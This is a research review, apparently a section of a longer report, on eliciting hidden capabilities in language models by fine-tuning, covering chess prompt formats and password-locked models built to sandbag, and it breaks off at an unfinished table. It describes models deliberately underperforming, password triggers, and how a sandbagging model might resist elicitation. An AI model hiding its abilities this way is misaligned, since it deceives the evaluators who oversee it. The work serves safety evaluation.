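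Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, varied the number of kinds of task in training over a wider range. They built 400 "environments", each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They withheld 50 environments and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with an otherwise identical set-up. All four models did better on the withheld environments as the number in training grew. This test is less strict than FLAN's because they chose the withheld environments at random instead of by family, so puzzles closely related to a withheld one could remain in training.

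The same pattern appears outside language models. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. When the number of prediction tasks drawn from the same tables was increased from 5 to tens of thousands, performance on unfamiliar tables went from barely better than chance to good.

### How many tasks, and how different

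The number of tasks in a training set is a poor guide to how different they are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines the two separately, using 480 small models and artificial tasks whose similarity can be expressed as an angle. The researchers varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the range of angles they covered from 15° to 180°. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range did well within that range and badly on tasks far outside it. Models did well on the distant tasks only when the range reached about 120°. If elicitation sets behave similarly, a thousand more biology questions, even on new topics within biology, may do little to bring out a model's ability in chemistry.

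Adding training tasks also makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the test, and a higher score may then be due to that one task rather than to breadth. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes a control for this. One of its withheld tasks is finding the number before a given number, so the researchers trained extra models without the closest training task, finding the number after a given number. They also controlled for practice time. Spreading a fixed budget over 16 tasks instead of 8 halves the training on each, so they gave one 16-task model twice as much training in total. An evaluator could use the same controls to find out whether a broad elicitation set works because of its breadth or because it includes a near copy of the test.

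Adding training tasks may also help less as their number grows. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) concludes that performance typically rises with the number of training tasks and then levels off. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports smaller gains as researchers trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 and then 85 environments, although the last step also added the fewest environments.

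A plateau in training is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit, because it may reflect only the limits of the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues took a model that its developers had already trained by reinforcement learning until improvement had largely stopped. Further training on the original data raised its average on six reasoning tests by 0.49 points. Training on the 400 environments instead raised it by 3.37 points, with less than a third of the computing power. Breadth may not explain the whole difference, since the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model's progress. Some of the gain may also be newly learned skill.

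## GPT-3.5 and chess: how the format of the training data changed the result

A training set can cover every kind of task in an evaluation and still be narrow if all its examples are written the same way. This seems to have mattered when Theodore Chapman fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to choose chess moves (*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, 2024). He found that the model's play after training depended on how he had written out the game. Unlike the password-locked models that researchers build for experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo had no deliberately hidden abilities.

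### The same game in two formats

Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the standard way to record a chess game as text. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a PGN record has a header with facts such as the event, the players and their ratings, followed by the moves in a shorthand called standard algebraic notation. The line "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and each player then moved a knight. Another common notation, FEN, describes the current position but not the moves that led to it.

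Chapman gave the chat model unfinished games in two formats. In "tournament notation", a single user message contained all the moves so far, numbered as in PGN but without the header. In "move-by-move notation", the game was a conversation, with one player's moves as the user's messages and the other player's as the assistant's. Both formats gave the same moves in the same order. A person reading the second format would only have to skip a line or two between moves.

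The test positions came from about 6,000 games between people on the website Lichess, about 500 games between versions of the chess engine Stockfish set to different strengths, and about 300 games played by GPT-3.5 models. Chapman picked a random point in each game and asked the model for the next move. His main measure was how often the model chose an illegal move. He also measured "regret", which is how much worse the position was, by Stockfish's evaluation, after the model's move than after Stockfish's preferred move. Regret was noisier, and he could compare models' regret only on positions where all of them had made legal moves, which left out many of the hardest positions.

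Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 made illegal moves about 5% of the time with the best prompt and a little over 25% of the time with the worst, counting only prompts that nearly always produced a recognizable chess move. Small changes to the prompt had large effects that were hard to predict. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a lot, but adding examples of correctly written moves made performance much worse.

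Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt. Training largely removed the differences between the five tournament-notation prompts, and the resulting models mostly chose the same moves. The models trained on move-by-move notation formed a second group, which still made more illegal moves. They also agreed with the trained tournament models less often than the *untrained* model did when given tournament notation. Chapman concludes that training on the conversation format failed to activate the same chess-playing behaviour.

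Each model was trained and tested in the same format, so an evaluator who had used only the conversation format would have had no obvious reason to distrust the result. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model's performance, which is supposed to be an upper limit on what prompts can achieve, can depend on a formatting choice the evaluator may not have thought about. It doesn't quite contradict the argument for that limit, because it mainly compares two sets of fine-tuned models.

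### Was the ability there?

The best evidence that GPT-3.5 could play chess comes from a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of replying in a chat. In the week the model was released, Carlini (2023) described it in *Playing chess with large language models* as good at chess despite not having been designed for the game. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives it an Elo chess rating of about 1800 to 2000, the level of a strong club player.

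Chapman gave this model an unfinished PGN file whose header listed a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi and a win for whichever side the model was playing. Without fine-tuning, the model made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. None of the fine-tuned chat models was as reliable.

This evidence is indirect, because the chat model is a different model and its chat training may have destroyed some of the ability. Chapman leaves open whether the chat format or the chat training was the cause. The comparison between the two formats doesn't have this problem, because all the models in it started from the same weights.

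Tournament notation probably worked better because the model had seen so much of it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5's data was similar, the model learned chess mostly from text in that notation. Fabien Roger, one of Greenblatt's co-authors on password-locked models, suggested a similar explanation in a comment on Chapman's post, and added that an unfamiliar format might make the model worse at chess. In that case, some of the difference between the formats would be a real loss of ability that training on good examples could not quickly undo.

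Roger's other questions were about the training itself:

- How many examples did Chapman use, and did he try different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data? Greenblatt and Roger's own experiments had shown that poor choices here can make fine-tuning much less effective.
- Did he repeat each training run? Results can vary from one run to the next.
- Did the model have good moves to learn from? Chapman used best-of-N fine-tuning, which, like expert iteration, depends on the model's own best attempts. Training on correct moves might have closed the gap.
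- Was OpenAI's fine-tuning service too weak? Roger suspected that it adjusted only a small set of added weights.

Roger thought the post's original title was too strong and proposed the current one. A second commenter added that small changes to a fine-tuning set-up, in formatting or otherwise, often affect the results. These objections limit what the experiment shows about fine-tuning in general. Evaluators still have reason for concern, because they may also have a limited number of examples, a single training run and a company's standard fine-tuning service.

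### Later experiments with chess

Later work supports the claim that format matters, though none of it repeats Chapman's comparison exactly. Willison (2024) summarizes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who found that most language models played terribly and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception. Dynomight then got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well by changing only the prompt. The two most useful changes were including three worked examples and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. Repeating the moves makes the model write out the game as a continuous record, which is close to the format that had worked for Chapman.

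Some models are more sensitive to board format than others. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compares boards drawn with Unicode symbols, boards drawn with keyboard characters, and FEN. Grok 3 Mini played about equally well with all three. OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with keyboard characters than with Unicode symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN. An evaluator can't assume that the best format for one model will be the best for another.

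A model fine-tuned on chess can still give inconsistent results. The developers of ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a large collection of chess games and writing, reported that telling it the current evaluation of the position raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) gave the same model a similar hint on a different set of puzzles, and accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which is within the margin of error. Tang suspects that such models are sensitive to the difficulty of the puzzles or the format of the prompt.

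A better format can't bring out an ability that a model doesn't have. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 19,200 chess positions, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models levelled off at solving about 25–30% of puzzles, and neither full PGN histories nor a different move notation measurably improved on FEN with standard notation. When given a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, the original models got every answer wrong. These models probably lacked the chess knowledge that GPT-3.5 had picked up in pretraining.

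GPT-3.5 and the other models in Chapman's work are now old. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on 559 puzzles, all with the same one-sentence instruction. GPT-4o Mini solved 5.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4%. Newer models may cope better with unfamiliar formats, as Grok 3 Mini seems to, but the o4-mini results suggest that the problem didn't disappear when models learned to reason at length.

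### Four ways of labelling the same tweets

The chess experiment didn't test whether training in one format carries over to another, but Chapman studied a related kind of transfer in a follow-up. He used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that he knew could tell whether a text is positive or negative when asked to. He gave it a vaguer instruction, to evaluate the text and output only its evaluation, and fine-tuned it on 256 tweets to show it what kind of evaluation he wanted. Each of four training sets used a different pair of labels.

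He then tested the models on new tweets, on a French translation of the task, and on an instruction to output the opposite of their evaluation:

| Label for a positive tweet | Label for a negative tweet | Worked in French | Ever worked with the opposite instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Horizontal | Vertical | Yes | No |

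All four sets of labels carry the same information, and the models did well on new tweets with each of them. A test on similar tweets would therefore not have revealed that models trained on two of the encodings couldn't follow the opposite instruction. Chapman trained three models for each encoding and tested them at several points in training. None of the models trained on the two unnatural encodings passed the opposite test at any of those points.

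He admits that this is a toy task. The answers were always a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step, so the models couldn't reason in writing first. He expects that such reasoning would have made the task much easier. The tweets were also few and alike, and a more varied training set might have prevented the failure. Chapman doubts this, because developers train models on far more varied data to refuse dangerous requests, and users still find ways around the refusals. That comparison isn't very close, since those users are looking for wordings that defeat the training, whereas an evaluator's test questions usually aren't designed to make the model fail.

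### Hyperpolation

Chapman describes the problem as one of "hyperpolation", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) divides generalization into three kinds. Suppose all the known data points lie on a straight line in a plane. Interpolation estimates values between the known points, and extrapolation estimates values further along the line. Hyperpolation estimates values away from the line, in a direction in which the data never varied.

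One of Ord's examples is the curved edge of the light that a lamp throws on a wall. The edge is a hyperbola with the equation

*f*(*x*) = √(*x*² + 1)

Someone who has seen only the wall might want to know the shape of the light in the rest of the room, which requires a second coordinate, *y*. If the wall is at *y* = 1, two of the possible answers are:

- *f*(*x*, *y*) = √(*x*² + *y*²), which is a cone
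- *f*(*x*, *y*) = √(*x*² + 1), which repeats the same curve at every distance from the lamp

Both equations fit every point on the wall exactly, but at *x* = 0 and *y* = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 1. More measurements of the wall would never show which equation is correct. Ord prefers the cone because it is simpler than its slice and has no arbitrary constant. He thinks hyperpolation has little hope of finding a unique answer when the whole is more complicated than the part one has seen.

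In the tweet experiment, the language and the instruction never varied during fine-tuning. A model could fit the tweets labelled 0 for positive with a rule like "judge the sentiment, then answer as instructed", or with "write 0 after a positive text". Only the first rule covers cases where the instruction changes. French was absent from the fine-tuning data too, yet all four models coped with it. Chapman attributes this to pretraining. The models already treated English and French versions of a task as similar, so the simplest change to their behaviour applied to both.

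A hundred thousand chess games in one format therefore contain no direct information about other formats. Whether the training carries over depends on what the model already knows. Ord leaves open whether a few examples just outside the familiar range would help much.

Chapman proposes searching for training examples that vary in as many ways as possible but all push the model's weights in a similar direction. A change that very different examples all produce is more likely to be a general solution. He tested a simpler way of building such a dataset on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. He trained models on one version of the task, sampled answers to an altered version until one was correct, and added that answer to the training data. The results were underwhelming, and he couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or needed a larger scale.

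### One evaluator against many outsiders

Chapman concludes more broadly that an evaluator's fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of what many people could achieve by fine-tuning the same model with their own formats. For example, suppose that one format in a hundred brings out a hidden ability and that people choose formats at random. An evaluator who tries five formats has about a 5% chance of finding a good one, but if 500 outsiders try one each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will find one.

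People don't choose formats at random, though, and the chess example is a weak case for this worry. PGN is the obvious way to write down a chess game, and Chapman says the better format was easy to find. An evaluator who tried even two or three formats would probably have included it. The worry is more serious for tasks with no standard format. Chapman's example is a set of tasks from the evaluation organization METR that test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help.

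Dynomight's work on GPT-4o shows how quickly an outsider can improve on discouraging results, in this case after about a week. But it took only one persistent person, and an evaluator could have done the same. Evaluators can also automate part of the search for better prompts. Lesort and colleagues ran six prompt-search methods on eight models for about $800 in total, varying the instructions and worked examples but not the board format. Some models improved, some didn't change and some got worse.

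How much the outsiders matter also depends on who they are and what they can do with the model. Clymer, in the Redwood Research post, argues that 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, because the contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled. No such team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, but when researchers publish a better technique, the evaluators can use it too. The developer can then repeat the tests and respond, if the model has stayed on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them if somebody later finds a better format.

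Chapman had hoped to show that particular past evaluations were wrong. By the follow-up, after five months of trying to understand when fine-tuning generalizes, he hadn't overturned any.

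## Password-locked models trained on a single subject

Nobody knew how well GPT-3.5's chat model could play chess, so Chapman couldn't say how much of its ability his fine-tuning had missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. In some experiments, the fine-tuning examples all came from one subject, while the test covered several. The work dates from 2024, and its main models have about 7 billion weights, which is small by today's standards.

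An earlier post from Redwood Research, *Password-locked models*, gives two reasons to study such models: to test how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organization could hide what its models can do.

### How the lock works

To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on a dataset with two parts:

- problems without the password, paired with weak answers
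- the same problems with the password, paired with strong answers

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the start and the end of the prompt. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." To fit this data, a model has to learn the specific password rather than give strong answers after any odd sentence.

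The weak answers came from a smaller model. It often made no meaningful attempt at the task, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate the strong answers. After that, its attempts were real but usually wrong. A locked model without its password therefore behaves like a less capable model, rather than refusing or writing nonsense.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of weak answers | Demonstrations for elicitation |
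|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

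The researchers used 40% of each task's problems for locking, 30% for elicitation and 20% for testing. The remaining 10% went to training the small model.

The ceiling in these experiments is the locked model's own score when the prompt includes the password. Researchers can use this score to calculate a recovery share. It also removes most of the doubt about whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it, because the model could already reach that score before any attempt at elicitation.

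Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether ordinary prompting could unlock the models. On MATH, including up to ten worked examples, paraphrasing the password, and using two simple jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's training) all failed to help. Only wordings very close to the password raised the score. An evaluator would therefore be unlikely to find the right prompt by chance. However, the researchers made no special effort to defend the models against clever prompts, so a more determined search might have succeeded.

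In one variation, the problem's language and notation replaced the password. The model learned to answer MATH problems well in English and poorly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few good demonstrations in Spanish were enough to make it answer correctly in Spanish. This is more encouraging than Chapman's result with the conversation format for chess, but Greenblatt and colleagues trained on correct solutions, while Chapman had only the model's own best attempts.

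### How few demonstrations it takes

Fine-tuning worked with very little data when the demonstrations came from the whole range of problems. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the researchers, reports in his talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight examples were enough for MATH. MMLU required a few hundred, which he attributes to its single-letter answers, since each example supplies only one token of information.

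The speed of unlocking on MATH already implies some transfer between subjects. Each MATH problem has one topic and one difficulty level, so if a demonstration on a single algebra problem restores most of the model's performance on the whole test, it must also improve performance on geometry. This is why Greenblatt and colleagues didn't find their single-topic results on MATH very surprising.

### Training on one subject and testing on all of them

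To test transfer directly, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of the locked models on 512 good demonstrations from one group of problems and other copies on 512 demonstrations from all the groups. Since the number of examples was the same, the difference between the two scores is the transfer gap.

They divided the problems in four ways and built two types of lock for each division, one with a single password for all groups and one with a separate password for each group. The table shows the models' scores without any password, before elicitation.

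| Division | Groups | Score with one shared password missing | Score with separate passwords missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH by topic | Algebra, geometry, numbers | 3% | 3% |
| MATH by difficulty | Levels 1–2, 3, 4, 5 | 4% | 31% |
| MMLU by subject | Biology, law, science and technology, miscellaneous | 35% | 39% |
| Code and MATH together | Code, MATH | 5% | 5% |

On MATH with the shared password, training on any one topic raised the average score across all three from 3% to roughly 45%, about the same as training on every topic. Training on any one difficulty level also worked as well as training on all of them, so a model trained only on solutions to the easiest problems recovered its ability on the hardest ones.

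Code and mathematics have much less in common, since the programming answers were C++ programs and the mathematics answers were worked solutions in prose and formulas. But a model locked on both tasks went from 5% to nearly 30% on average after training on only one. If training had restored performance only on the task it covered, the average would have reached only about 17%, assuming the hidden gap was about the same size for both.

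These averages include the group used in training, which makes transfer look somewhat better than it was. In an appendix, Greenblatt and colleagues report that transfer was still strong on the other groups alone, even with as few as 4 demonstrations for MATH and code and 16 for MMLU. In a post about the work, Roger and Greenblatt describe single-subject demonstrations as roughly as efficient as demonstrations from the full range of subjects.

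MMLU was the exception. Training on one subject still unlocked a good deal of performance on the others, but how much depended on the training subject. An evaluator who had questions from a less helpful subject would have underestimated the model's performance.

The MMLU groups were also broad. "Biology" included psychology, nutrition and clinical medicine, and "miscellaneous" included prehistory and econometrics. A sample of 512 questions from one group is therefore more varied than the word "subject" suggests, and an evaluator whose questions are all about a narrower topic, such as virology, might see less transfer.

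Greenblatt and colleagues named the subject in every prompt to make it easy for the model to treat the MMLU subjects separately. They suggest that transfer happened anyway because the correct answer in general is more salient to the model than the correct answer in biology specifically. A weight update that makes correct answers more likely would then affect every subject, even if all the examples come from one.

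### Separate passwords for separate subjects

Training on one subject unlocked the others about as well when each subject had its own password as when they all shared one. Separate passwords should make transfer harder, because they encourage the model to distinguish between subjects during training. The model learns to give strong answers in algebra only if the prompt contains the algebra password, and to give weak ones if it contains the geometry password.

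The strength of this evidence depends on how well the locks hid the model's ability. When each difficulty level had its own password, the model solved 31% of the MATH problems without a password and only around 50% with the right one, so most of its ability was visible before elicitation began. Greenblatt and colleagues found that these locks worked less well when the groups were hard to tell apart, as difficulty levels are. The results for MATH topics and for code with MATH are better evidence, because those models scored only 3% and 5% without a password.

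Even with separate locks, the model responded to any missing password in the same way, by imitating a small, weak model. Training on algebra may have weakened that imitation across all the passwords. In a larger test at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues also found strong transfer between tasks in a model that underperformed broadly, except when the training task was tic-tac-toe.

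### A subject left out of the lock

In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues left one group of problems out of the locking data. For example, they locked a model on geometry and numbers but gave it no algebra problems, with or without the password. They then fine-tuned it on algebra demonstrations to see whether the lock would be weaker in algebra and whether that would make the model easier to unlock.

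The researchers describe training on a domain outside the lock as not "very effective", but the algebra demonstrations did improve the model's algebra, at about the same rate as in a model whose locking data had included algebra. The published scores for this experiment cover only the group left out of the locking data, so they don't show whether demonstrations from outside that data restore ability on the subjects inside it, such as geometry and numbers.

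There was no shortcut because the lock had spread to algebra. Without the password, the model did badly at algebra too, even though the locking data contained none.

This fits well with the strong transfer in the other experiments. Both results make sense if the models learned one general rule, roughly "without the password, answer like the small model", instead of a rule for each subject. Such a rule would also apply to subjects that were absent when the model learned it, which would explain why the lock spread to algebra. Demonstrations in one subject would have unlocked the rest because correcting the rule in one subject also corrects it in the others.

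None of these experiments, therefore, trained a model on a subject where it was already performing at its full ability. An evaluator could easily do this by accident. For instance, a model might conceal its ability to answer questions about chemical weapons but answer school chemistry questions as well as it can. Training it on school chemistry would then have little underperformance to correct.

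*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes a test that comes closer to this situation. The researchers instructed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems but do its best on everything else. They then fine-tuned it on other tasks, using answers from a smaller model. One version used solutions to programming problems, and another used ordinary chat replies in the style of a pirate.

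Both kinds of data recovered a substantial part of the model's performance on the Olympiad problems when the instruction to underperform was in the prompt during this training, but neither did when it appeared only in the final test. The training had made the model worse at following the instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), including the one to underperform, but hadn't given it any aversion to underperforming.

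Two other kinds of training worked even when the instruction appeared only in the test. Both trained the model on programming solutions that ignored an instruction in the user's message, which also made it worse at following its system prompt. Similarity of subject can't explain these results, because pirate talk and programming are unrelated to Olympiad mathematics. The results depended on whether the training weakened the mechanism behind the underperformance.

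### Evidence for a single switch

More recently, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for such a mechanism inside locked models in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers representing the text so far. The researchers compared these numbers when a model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and used the average difference to define a direction. They then tried resetting the numbers along that direction alone, at a single layer, without changing any of the model's weights.

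They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The change restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery share was 96%. So in these models, something close to a single internal switch controlled most of the underperformance. If a password lock works the same way, demonstrations from one subject could restore the model's ability in others.

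All the tests used multiple-choice science questions, so they don't show that one switch covers subjects as different as law and programming. Locking a model also doesn't always create such a switch. Tan and colleagues built another lock that disrupts the model's internal state across many layers, and no change at a single layer could undo it.

Password-locked models are still a standard test bed for elicitation methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), for example, uses eleven of them.

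### Demonstrations weaker than the model

The single-subject experiments all used high-quality demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tested poorer ones separately, by fine-tuning locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their full ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. The researchers think the locked models outperformed Llama-7B because they couldn't fully reproduce its mistakes.

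In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3's abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test, because training on the older model's answers may have limited the newer model's performance.

Good demonstrations can also fall short if the model can't imitate them well. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations never brought the locked model to its full performance. Fine-tuning on answers from the strong model behind the lock came very close. That model had been trained partly with reinforcement learning, which had improved it beyond what it could learn from GPT-4's explanations.

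An evaluator with demonstrations for only one subject may well have mediocre ones, and these experiments don't show what happens when both problems are present. If the two effects simply combined, training on mediocre algebra demonstrations would also raise performance in geometry, but only part of the way.

Reinforcement learning can make up for poor demonstrations if someone can recognize good answers. On its own, it recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right. It did worse on MATH because Pythia-1B was so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Training first on just 16 mediocre demonstrations helped a great deal.

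Later work supports this combination. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on mathematics, science and programming problems, then tried to restore their performance using supervision from much weaker models. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99% of full performance, and neither method was reliable alone. Fine-tuning disrupted the pattern of wrong answers, which produced some correct ones for reinforcement learning to reward.

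### Locks that are deeper than fine-tuning

One objection is that the locks may be shallow, because fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially and further fine-tuning can easily reverse the change. The experiments show signs of this. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on a few more *weak* answers slightly raised its score, which shouldn't happen if the lock is solid. Greenblatt and colleagues calculate that this effect can account for only a small part of their results.

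To examine deeper locks, they trained transformers with 18 million weights on a toy task. The model receives four digits and a list of functions to apply in order. Given the functions "fn3 fn5" and the digits 1 6 1 8, it has to write 0 9 0 7 and then 0 0 7 9. Without the password, a locked model treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the digits unchanged.

Some of these models learned the task first and were then locked through fine-tuning. Others learned the task and the lock together from the start, so they never gave good answers without the password. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. Among those locked by fine-tuning, more locking data also made unlocking harder. But a small number of demonstrations was enough to remove every kind of lock.

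This is some evidence that fine-tuning can recover abilities hidden by deeper training, but the toy experiment tested only how much data that takes. Its demonstrations came from the same task as the test, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on one subject would also unlock others in a model that was locked from the start.

### Unusually salient abilities

The hidden abilities were also unusually easy to bring out compared with those in real models. The researchers had trained each locked model directly on strong answers to the same kind of problem, so fine-tuning only had to make the model give such answers without the password. An ordinary model may never have practised the dangerous task. If so, it would have to combine separate pieces of knowledge to answer, and fine-tuning might need more examples or transfer less well.

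Greenblatt and colleagues propose several ways to make the test more realistic. One is to hide a skill that the original model shows only occasionally. Another is to hide a skill that emerges from a combination of simpler ones, without training on examples of the skill itself. They also suggest generating the weak answers by prompting the strong model to behave incompetently, since these answers would be easier for the model to imitate.

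Salience matters most for accidental failures, such as a model that does badly because nobody has found the right format. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about these failures than about deliberate sandbagging, where the model presumably knows what a good answer looks like. For sandbagging, they advise that evaluators can begin fine-tuning without a large and diverse dataset, because even a small set of demonstrations can prevent a large underestimate on tasks like the ones they studied.

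Roger and Greenblatt point out that their results on transfer may be too optimistic, because nobody in their experiments was trying to control how the effects of training would spread. A model that was underperforming on purpose might be able to influence what it learned from the demonstrations. For instance, it could become better at algebra while continuing to hold back in geometry.

In a proposed harsher test of elicitation by reinforcement learning, a team of adversaries retrains the model at intervals during elicitation. The adversaries may change its behavior on anything outside the training examples, as long as it still does realistically well on those examples. An elicitation method that succeeded under those conditions would not depend on the lock happening to open everywhere at once.

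## Models that underperform on one task or in one setting

The strong transfer between subjects in the 2024 experiments came from models that underperformed in every subject on the test, including the training subject. Taylor and colleagues also built Oak, a locked model that underperforms only on a hacking exercise, and compared it with Cedar, a locked model that underperforms on most kinds of task. Fine-tuning on a different task recovered much of Cedar's hidden ability at hacking but none of Oak's.

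### A broad lock and a narrow one

Both models started out as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Their developers trained them to imitate the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the prompt contained a password.

The team trained Cedar's lock on very general data, about 80% of it educational text and the rest chat conversations and grade-school mathematics. They trained Cedar to predict each next token with the same probabilities as Llama 8B if the password was missing, and as Llama 70B if it was present. The data included nothing from the tests the researchers used later, but Cedar still underperformed on those tests.

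Most of Oak's training data consisted of fictional hacking exercises. The system prompt in such exercises lists the tools that the model can use, and usually indents parts of the list by four spaces. Oak's password is the size of this indent. Oak underperforms when the indent is four spaces and does better when it is two. A test without tools has no such list, so it doesn't trigger the lock.

The hacking test, Intercode CTF, has 78 exercises in which the model uses a command line and Python to find a string of text hidden in a simulated computer. Oak solves 28% of them with the usual layout and 41% with the two-space layout. The two-space layout gives Oak no information about hacking, so a prompt that uses it counts as reasonable under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, though few evaluators would think to try it.

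Oak's main problem is that it writes commands the surrounding software can't interpret. It often labels a tool's name "function" when the software expects "name", so the command never runs. The team noted that more tolerant software might eliminate the difference between Oak's locked and unlocked scores. An evaluator can easily mistake such failures for a lack of hacking ability.

The comparison between the two models isn't perfectly controlled. There is only one model of each kind, and they differ in training data and method as well as in how broad the lock is. Oak, for instance, learned from sampled answers instead of full sets of probabilities.

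### One demonstration of the task itself

A second team, acting as evaluators, tried to bring out the models' full ability with as little training as possible. For each test, they looked for a question that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, consistently got right and the model under study consistently got wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on a single transcript of Claude's solution, repeating it up to 64 times. They saved copies of the model at several points during training and kept the one that scored highest on the whole test.

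The table shows the results for both models. The last column gives the score of an ordinary Llama 70B after the same training.

| Model and test | Without password | With password | After one demonstration | Llama 70B after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Cedar, programming (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 48% | 53% | 50% |
| Cedar, hacking (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
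| Cedar, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking (Intercode CTF) | 28% | 41% | 64% | 63% |

One demonstration raised every score above its level with the password. For example, Cedar's recovery share on the hacking test is (59 − 31) ÷ (58 − 31), or 104%. Cedar and Oak also ended up close to where an ordinary Llama 70B ends up, which suggests that little of the lock was left.

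Small differences in the table don't mean much. Each hacking exercise is worth more than a percentage point, and keeping the best of several copies favours whichever one got lucky.

Tic-tac-toe is a special case because the model's opponent always plays the same way. A model can therefore win by copying the moves in the demonstration, so training on the game may raise its score without revealing any hidden skill. This happened with Maple, an honest model in the same project, whose score rose from 5% to 59%.

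### One demonstration of a different task

To measure transfer, Taylor and colleagues took the copies that had done best on their own task and tested them on the others. Training on a single science transcript raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. The transcript showed Cedar how to answer a science question, so Cedar couldn't have learned these skills from it, and the training almost certainly weakened the lock.

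Even so, science training didn't bring out all of Cedar's hacking ability. Cedar reached about 48% on the hacking test after the science demonstration and 59% after a hacking demonstration, a transfer gap of about 11 points. The science demonstration recovered 17 of the 27 points that the password unlocks, or 63%. An evaluator who took 48% as the limit of what prompts could achieve would have set that limit 10 points too low.

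Demonstrations from the other tests, except tic-tac-toe, also carried over well for Cedar. Taylor and colleagues don't explain the exception. One possible reason is that Llama 8B, the model Cedar imitates, scores 97% at this game. Cedar can learn to play well while still imitating it, so the training may leave the lock in place.

By contrast, training Oak on one demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised its score on that test by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking.

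| Model | Demonstration | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
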